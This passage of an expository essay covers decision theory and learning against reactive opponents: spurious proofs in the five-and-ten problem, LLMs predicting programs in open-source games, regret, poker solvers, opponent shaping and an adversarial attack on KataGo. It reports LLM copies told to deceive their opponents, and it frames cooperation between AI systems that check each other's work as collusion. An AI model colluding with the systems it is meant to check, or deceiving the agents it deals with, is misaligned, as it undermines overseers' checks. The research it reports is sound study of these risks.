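A player can easily imagine submitting a different program, but a deterministic program that chooses by comparing its own options must reason about something logically impossible. Its code and input allow only one output, so a statement that begins "if this program gave a different output" is what philosophers call a *counterpossible*. The closest-world account of counterfactuals doesn't help, because the program gives the same output in every possible world. FairBot avoids the problem because it only looks for a proof about its opponent and never compares its own options.

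The *five-and-ten problem* shows how such a comparison can go badly wrong. In Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a program can take $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It can read its own code, and it searches at length for proofs of statements of the form "if the program takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10.

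The program takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though it seems certain to take the $10. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". If P has a proof, the program will find a proof favouring the $5 and take the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. So if P has a proof, P is true. This can be proved in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof, which the program finds before taking the $5.

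Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof is valid, but P is true only because the program acts on the proof. More thinking wouldn't correct the error. Löb's theorem produces a self-fulfilling proof here, as it does for two FairBots, but this one leaves the program worse off.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. The expected payoff of an action, given that the agent takes it, is undefined if the agent is certain not to take it, because the calculation divides zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the payoff defined, but not necessarily sensible. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent always takes the left path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects damaged circuits to cause other disasters, so going right looks terrible. The disasters are linked to what might make the agent go right,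 not to the effects of going right. Soares and Fallenstein call such links spurious correlations.

The agent could also occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This often works, but Demski and Garrabrant describe a case where the agent would learn the wrong lesson. An applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read her source code. The interviewer might not foresee a rare random theft, or might not think it worth punishing, so stealing would appear profitable. But if her policy were to steal, the interviewer would see this and not hire her. The trial of self-driving cars that chose their style at random was misleading for the same reason.

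### Two ways to make sense of impossible choices

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) look for a method that policy-level decision theories could use to evaluate what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output.

Soares and Fallenstein's first approach uses a diagram. In an ordinary causal diagram of a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, the two actions are separate, so defecting looks better. Soares and Fallenstein add a point for the algorithm itself, with arrows to both actions. Setting that point to an action makes both programs take it, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. The diagram can also represent an opponent who matches the agent's action 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Cooperating then earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3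 = 1.4.

The hard part is drawing the diagram. Whoever draws it has to recognise that two physical processes run the same algorithm, even if one is in another programming language or has deliberately obscure code. They also need a rule for how changing one algorithm's output affects other algorithms, and Soares and Fallenstein know of no such rule. The effect is clear for a program that copies the agent, but not for one that reasons from a rough model of the agent or merely tends to reach similar conclusions.

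The second approach replaces the diagram with a search for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action and a proof that "if the algorithm outputs this action, this outcome follows". It selects the first action for which it finds such a proof. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, it finds no proof that either action leads to a payoff of 3, but it finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. Nobody has to specify which parts of the world run the algorithm, because the proof establishes that.

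This approach can fail when it analyses another program. Suppose High gives a payoff of 3, Medium 2 and Low 1, and the method has to find the best action for a program that always outputs Low. Arithmetic can prove that this program doesn't output Medium, so it can also prove "if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3", since the first part is false. If the method considers Medium before High, it will wrongly recommend Medium.

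The method doesn't make this mistake about itself. Suppose arithmetic could prove that the method won't select Medium. There would then be a proof that Medium leads to the best outcome, so the method would select either Medium or another action with the same kind of proof. Selecting Medium would contradict the original proof. If the method selects the other action, the proof about that action is genuine because the method does take it, so the method gets the best outcome.

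Even so, nobody could run the method as described, because it must know whether a proof exists, however long the search would take. It also needs certainty, and there may be no proof to find if chance affects the outcome or if other agents are searching for proofs about what the method will select. Working with averages instead brings back the problem of assigning probabilities given an impossible event. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that there may be no satisfactory general method.

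### What an opponent could gain

An opponent can profit from a faulty method of comparing options if he understands how it fails. Suppose he keeps whichever note the program leaves in the five-and-ten problem. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that a program that acts on spurious proofs will do so whether it finds them itself or an adversary supplies them. If he gives the program the spurious proof, it takes the $5 and he gets $10 instead of $5. He hasn't threatened the program, and he hasn't lied to it, because the statement he proved is true.

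The proposed defence is for the program to defy any proof about its own action. If it finds a proof that it won't take the $10, it takes the $10. No such proof can then exist, as long as the axioms prove only truths. But a program that defied every proof about itself would lose the benefits of being predictable. FairBot could never prove that such a program would cooperate, so FairBot would defect against it.

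Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar choice for an agent whose opponent can predict its actions and decide what to tell it. If several predictions would each come true once the agent heard them, the opponent can choose the agent's action by announcing the prediction he prefers. The message that got $100 million from an EDT investment program worked in much the same way. If the agent always did the opposite of what the opponent announced, he could not announce a correct prediction. The agent can do better by choosing in advance how to respond to each possible announcement.

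### Language models that read code

Programs that analyse each other have not done well in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which entrants could read each other's code. Analysing code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament provided a built-in way to simulate the opponent instead.

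Language models can often tell what a program will do without proving it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced all names with random strings. This task was easier than FairBot's, because the strategies faced a fixed opponent that didn't read their code.

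Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. The copies could revise their programs nine times after seeing the opponent's previous version. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, "cooperative" copies to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and "deceptive" copies to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies tried more tricks but did not earn much more than their opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the payoff-maximisers always took over.

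These results are weak evidence on whether visible code itself makes cooperation possible, because the programs played ten rounds against each other at a time, and strategies such as tit for tat can encourage cooperation in a repeated game without reading any code. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first version and relied more on the history of play in later ones.

Duclaux and colleagues study the one-shot game and vary how much information the programs get about each other. Each program receives only the probabilities that its opponent is one program or another. If each player can always change her program's action without changing what her opponent's program receives, the equilibria in which neither player randomises have the same outcomes as in the original game, so mutual cooperation is no longer among them. Testing a program on a limited set of inputs raises a similar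 problem, since the program may behave differently on all the others.

In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could survive in equilibrium and the amount that emerged in simulated populations where successful programs spread. They don't treat this as good news, because cooperation in their Prisoner's Dilemma represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. Someone who relies on such checks may want the systems to know less about each other.

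## How can an agent learn against an opponent that reacts to it?

A player who can read her opponent's program can work out how he would respond to anything she might do. Most players have to learn this from experience, which shows them only how the opponent responded to what they actually did. Learning theorists judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by doing something else. One definition of regret assumes the opponent's moves would have stayed the same, and another accounts for how he would have reacted to the change.

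### Two kinds of regret

Suppose the agent plays T rounds. In round t she takes action xₜ, her opponent makes the move zₜ, and she earns u(xₜ, zₜ). Her *external regret* is

max_a Σ u(a, zₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, zₜ),

where both sums run over all T rounds. The first sum is what she would have earned by taking the same action a every time if her opponent's moves had stayed as they were. Her *policy regret* uses the moves he would have made instead:

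max_a Σ u(a, zₜ(a)) − Σ u(xₜ, zₜ),

where zₜ(a) is his move in round t if she had taken action a from the start. If he takes no notice of what she does, the two are equal.

They can be very different if the opponent reacts to the agent's moves. Suppose the agent plays 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. If the agent always defects, it gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99.

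| Agent's play | Earnings | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 102 | 0 | 98 |
| Always cooperates | 200 | 100 | 0 |

The defector has no external regret because no fixed action would have earned more than defecting against her opponent's actual moves, one cooperation followed by 99 defections. But if she had always cooperated, her opponent would have too, and she would have earned 200.

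Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against either move, so a player's external regret in this prisoner's dilemma is the number of times she cooperated. To keep it low, she has to defect in almost every round. Tit for tat then defects in almost every round too, and she earns about 1 per round instead of the 2 she would get if both cooperated.

Learning theorists say a learner has no regret if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Against tit for tat, no strategy achieves this for both kinds of regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, proved that the two kinds can conflict in this way even when the opponent remembers only a few moves.

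Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret because they thought external regret lost much of its meaning against an opponent who adapts. External regret compares the learner's result with what it would have got by making different moves while the opponent still responded to its original ones, which could never happen. They also point out that a learner can lower its external regret by making the alternatives look worse. For example, if an action always provokes the harshest possible response, a learner that keeps repeating it will have almost no external regret, because every other action would have done just as badly against that response.

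### Opponents with long and short memories

Low policy regret is a better goal, but no learner can guarantee it against every opponent. Suppose an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects forever. If the agent defects in the first round to see what happens, she can earn at most 102 over 100 rounds, whatever she learns from it, while always cooperating would have earned her 200.

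Arora, Dekel and Tewari's proof uses an opponent of this kind. He picks an action that the learner is likely to take first. If she takes it, she loses 1 in every later round whatever she does, and otherwise she loses nothing. With two actions, she starts with one of them at least half the time, so he can make her lose at least 500 on average over 1,001 rounds. If she had always taken the other action, she would have lost nothing. Her external regret is still zero, because no later choice would have made any difference.

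The situation is better if the opponent remembers only her last m moves. The learner can then repeat each action for a block of rounds, record the average result, and let an ordinary no-regret algorithm treat the block as a single round. Once a block has lasted longer than his memory, his responses depend only on the action she is testing. These are her average earnings per round against tit for tat in blocks of ten:

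| | After a block of cooperating | After a block of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates for ten rounds** | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| **Agent defects for ten rounds** | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Cooperating now earns 0.8 more than defecting, whatever she did in the previous block, so an algorithm that minimises external regret over blocks will learn to cooperate. Against tit for tat, any block of three or more rounds is long enough for this.

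Testing in blocks slows down learning. If the original algorithm's external regret grows no faster than T^q, the block version's policy regret grows no faster than T^(1/(2−q)). For many algorithms q is 1/2, which gives T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is 1,000 for the original algorithm and 10,000 for the block version, or 0.001 and 0.01 per round. The best block length is then about 100 rounds. Longer blocks would give the algorithm fewer results to learn from, and with shorter blocks, more of each result would reflect the opponent's response to the previous block.

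*Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) proved that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no learner can guarantee better than T^(2/3) against every opponent who remembers one move, even if she finds out after each round what every action would have earned.

Feng and Loh's opponents can change how they reward each action from round to round. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) instead assumes that the opponent responds to the learner's recent policies according to a fixed rule. The learner can therefore learn the rule, which reduces policy regret to about √T. The result covers games with a hidden state that changes as the players act and that each player observes only partially, as when a security system defends a network against attackers.

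Arora's algorithm keeps a list of models of the world and the opponent that fit the data so far. It picks the model that predicts the highest achievable reward and follows the best policy for that model until the data contradict it or a time limit runs out. If the prediction was right, the learner does well. Otherwise, the learner can rule that model out. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on the √T growth.

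The theorem requires the signs to reveal enough about the hidden state. It also requires the opponent's response to change smoothly as the learner's policy changes. The smoothness requirement excludes many rational opponents. In Conitzer's game of Up and Down, for example, the opponent switches abruptly from Right to Left when the agent's probability of playing Up passes one half.

### How poker programs use regret

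In a two-player zero-sum game, minimising external regret is enough to find a strategy that is safe against an opponent who reacts. If both players' average external regret is less than ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, so each is nearly a minimax strategy. A program can therefore learn by playing against itself and then use its average strategy against people.

*Regret matching* is a simple way to learn against an opponent that reacts. For each action, the agent keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than her actual strategy did. She then chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. Suppose she plays a version of matching pennies in which she wins 3 from her opponent if both coins show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if they differ. Both players use regret matching and start by choosing each side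 half the time. Heads would have earned her 1 on average instead of 0.5, so she switches to heads. Tails would have lost him less, so he switches to tails. In the second round she therefore loses 1, when tails would have won 1. Her totals are now 0.5 for heads and 1.5 for tails, so in the third round she plays heads a quarter of the time. The players keep adjusting to each other, but over many rounds the average frequency of heads approaches one third for both, which is the equilibrium.

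Poker has too many strategies for a program to keep a regret total for each one. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which keeps separate regret totals for each situation a player can recognise, such as holding a particular hand after a particular series of bets. The paper proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets in all these situations, so a program can limit overall regret by reducing the regret in each situation separately.

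To calculate the regret at a situation I, the program supposes that the player did everything she could to get there. The *counterfactual value* of I is what she would then earn on average if she followed her current strategy from that point and everyone else followed theirs throughout. The regret for not having taken action a there is

P₋ᵢ(I) · [value of taking a at I − value of her current strategy at I],

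where P₋ᵢ(I) is the probability that the other players and the deal would have let her reach I if she had tried.

The centipede game illustrates this, although it isn't zero-sum. Suppose Ann's current strategy is to stop at move 1, but to pass if she ever reaches move 3. Bob passes at move 2 with probability 0.3 and always stops at move 4. At move 3, Ann would earn 4 by stopping and 3 by passing, so her regret for not stopping there is 0.3 × (4 − 3) = 0.3. The weight of 0.3 leaves out Ann's own choices, so she has this regret even though she never reaches move 3. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) points out that counterfactual values are therefore defined even for states that a player's own strategy avoids. If Bob never passed at move 2, the weight and the regret would both be zero.

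This is a more limited counterfactual than the ones Stalnaker and Binmore argued about. The calculation changes what Ann does but keeps Bob's strategy fixed, so he draws no conclusions from her surprising pass. He adjusts in later rounds of training, when his own totals have changed.

Zinkevich and colleagues applied the method to two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and almost 10¹⁸ states. They grouped similar hands to reduce this to about 1.65 × 10¹² states, and two billion rounds of self-play took less than 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, the best possible opponent could win only 0.0022 of a small bet per hand from the resulting strategy, whereas a player who always folds loses 0.75. An opponent in the full game could win more by exploiting differences between hands that the program treats as the same.

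*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later version of the method, CFR+, which resets any negative total to zero so that an action that did badly early on can come back into use quickly. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used it to solve two-player limit hold'em almost exactly. Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus did the same in the six-player game in 2019. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, both programs computed their basic strategies with variants of the method that sample parts of the game instead of going through all of it. The equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover six players, so the evidence for Pluribus's strategy is its results in play.

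### Learning the value of actions when the policy matters

Many reinforcement learning programs are *value-based*. They estimate how much reward each action leads to in each situation and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues studied such programs in settings where rewards also depend on the program's policy. They proved that if a program keeps exploring and settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it uses is the best one given that the program follows that policy.

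In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 if full. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, which is also the probability that the program takes only that box. Taking only the opaque box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 5 + 10p. A program that compares actions finds that taking both is always worth 5 more, so it learns to take both and earns 5. But the average reward for the whole policy is 5 + 5p, so the program would have earned 10 by always taking only the opaque box. Taking only the opaque box now and then doesn't help, because it hardly changes the policy that the predictor responds to.

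The same learning process can work well against an opponent in a zero-sum game. If the opponent sees the program's policy and responds optimally, only minimax strategies are ratifiable, so a program that settles on a policy will have learned to guard against the worst case.

However, a learning agent may never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't do this, so it never settles. A *softmax* program can, because it chooses actions of similar estimated value with similar probabilities. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant where dying in Aleppo is half as bad as dying in Damascus, and the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The program reliably learned this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

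Softmax programs fail in other cases. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions and proved that such a program almost never settles in it. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the program, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth -10. The program kept cycling between the three actions, and they suspect, but could not prove, that it would cycle forever.

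A program could instead estimate the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues note that this would avoid these problems in principle, though it is unclear how practical it is. There are many more policies than actions, and the program may have to use each policy for some time before others respond to it.

### When the opponent is learning too

Tit for tat follows a fixed rule, but many opponents learn as they go and try to increase their own payoff. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues found that the two kinds of regret no longer conflict if both players use *stable* no-regret algorithms, which barely change their behaviour when a few of the other player's recent moves change. Many standard algorithms are stable, and two players who use them will have neither kind of regret.

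That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it uses a narrower definition of policy regret that counts only the opponent's reaction to the learner's last few moves. In the game of Up and Down, two no-regret learners end up playing Up and Left, and the agent earns 1 per round. If she had played Down for only the last few rounds, her opponent would still have played Left and she would have earned 0, so she has no regret under the narrower definition. But if she had played Down from the start, he would have learned to play Right, and she would have earned almost 2 per round.

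Arora and colleagues (2018) also describe where play can end up under policy regret, a broader form of regret that accounts for the other players' reactions. Learners with no external regret approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which nobody would gain by switching to a fixed action if the others carried on as before. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such pattern is mutual defection. Learners with no policy regret approach a *policy equilibrium*, which allows for the others' reactions. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, but not the other way round. For example, two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate have no policy regret, because either would soon suffer for switching to defection.

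An agent who knows that her opponent is a no-regret learner can exploit him. Suppose the opponent in the game of Up and Down always picks the action that would have earned him the most so far, and picks Right if the two are tied. The agent plays Down for 50 rounds, which puts Right 50 points ahead of Left. She then plays Up for 50 rounds. Left catches up by one point per round but never overtakes Right before the game ends, so he plays Right throughout. She earns 50 × 2 + 50 × 3 = 250, or 2.5 per round, as much as she would from the best mixed commitment. He earns 50 and has no external regret, because always playing Left would also have earned him 50.

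Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan showed in 2019 that a player who knows the payoffs can earn nearly as much against any no-regret learner as she could by committing to her best strategy in advance. She can earn even more in certain games against some common learning algorithms. A learner can prevent this extra gain by minimising *swap regret*, which measures how much he would have gained by replacing one of his actions with another every time he used it.

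An opponent who can reproduce the learner's calculations can do more damage. EXP3, a popular algorithm for choosing between slot-machine arms, picks each arm with a probability based on past results. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary who calculates the same probabilities and sets each arm's loss equal to its probability of being picked. EXP3 ends up choosing all the arms equally often. With two arms, it keeps losing half a point per round, whereas someone who always pulled the same arm would lose less and less.

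### Learners that shape their opponents

Opponent shaping makes this kind of influence part of the learning process. Ordinary learners, which researchers in this field call *naive*, treat the opponent's current strategy as fixed when they improve their own. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, developed an algorithm, LOLA, that allows for how the opponent is about to learn. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA changes it to increase

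V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the opponent's next step if he is a naive learner, and η is his step size. Because V₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can influence the direction of that step.

Take a simplified repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent cooperates with probability k if her opponent cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. He cooperates with probability q in every round. Their average payoffs are

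agent: 1 + (2 − k)q, opponent: 1 + (2k − 1)q.

If the agent is naive, she sees that raising k would cost her q for each unit, so she lowers it until she never cooperates. But his payoff rises with q if k is above one half, so by returning more of his cooperation she can teach him to cooperate. Each unit of k adds 2η to his next change in q, and each unit of q is worth 2 − k to her. Under LOLA, the net benefit of raising k is therefore

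2η(2 − k) − q.

If η is 0.5, the benefit is 2 − k − q, which is positive until both probabilities reach 1. She therefore raises k to 1, which is tit for tat. If η is only 0.05, the benefit is positive only while q is below 0.1 × (2 − k), so she stops teaching him once he cooperates more than occasionally. This is because LOLA looks only one step ahead, and the benefits of teaching a slow learner come later.

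In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA learners learned tit for tat and cooperated, while pairs of naive learners usually defected. But LOLA treats the opponent as naive, which is wrong when both players use it. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each player acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return.

An agent can also use shaping to exploit its opponent. If the agent above keeps k at 0.6, her opponent earns 1 + 0.2q, so he gains by cooperating more, and a naive learner will raise q to 1. He then earns 1.2 and she earns 2.4, more than the 2 she would get from mutual cooperation. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such *extortion* strategies in 2012. They work on an opponent who will accept any improvement. An opponent who resented the split might refuse to cooperate, as many responders in the ultimatum game refuse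 low offers, and both would then get 1.

Later methods don't need to know the opponent's learning rule. In 2022 Chris Lu and colleagues introduced one that treats each whole game as a single move in a longer game. The agent tries different ways of playing over many games and learns which ones lead the opponent to change in ways that benefit the agent.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to language models, using copies of Gemma 2, a small model. A naive copy updated after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after five games, so it could learn from how its opponent had changed. Two naive copies learned to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, the shaper steered a naive copy into outcomes that the shaper could exploit. In games where the players' interests were closer,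 shaping helped both players coordinate.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a program to find the learning rule itself, aiming for one that would earn as much as possible over a long series of games. The rule sees only the agent's own payoffs and the moves in each game. When an agent using the rule played a naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both began by cooperating about half the time. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in only 16.4%.

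Another test supports the claim that the agent shaped its opponent. When the researchers replayed the games with the agent using its final strategy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The agent had therefore produced the cooperation by changing its strategy as the opponent learned. When two agents using the same rule played each other, they cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

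The rule had the highest average score in a tournament of five games, but in chicken it often crashed into other shapers because neither side would swerve. In a more complex game about collecting coins, it learned much like an ordinary learner and showed no sign of shaping.

Cooperation can also emerge without a special method for shaping. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained programs to play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each program played half its games against another learning program and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The programs weren't told which kind of opponent they were facing, so they had to work out its strategy during the game and adapt.

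The researchers trained programs in stages to find out why this led to cooperation. A program that had learned to adapt within a game was easy to extort, and a new program trained against it learned to extort it. When two extorting programs then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became cooperative. If the researchers told the programs who their opponents were, or left out the fixed strategies, the programs ended up defecting. The result depends on a fairly particular mixture of opponents. It also suggests that being open to influence can help a player whose opponent is open to it too.

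### Beating a superhuman Go program

A program can play extremely well and still lose most of its games to an opponent trained to beat it. The program KataGo became stronger than any human at Go, a two-player zero-sum board game, by playing against itself. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed during the training, and the attacking program predicted KataGo's replies when planning its own moves. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

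Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo by getting the program to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. People could learn the trick too, and a strong amateur used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help during the games.

An exact minimax strategy would have no such weakness, but self-play on a game as large as Go only approximates one. KataGo had learned mostly from positions that good players reach, and its training opponents, which were versions of itself, had little to gain from building these rings. It probably played such positions badly because they hardly ever arose in training, so mistakes in them had almost no effect on its results.

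KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others, which were repeatedly training the program against new attackers and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring trick. Lee and colleagues had partial success with a similar defence in the much simpler game of matching pennies. After six rounds of training against purpose-built exploiters, the most that such an opponent could win against their learning rule fell from 0.376 to 0.144 per round of play.
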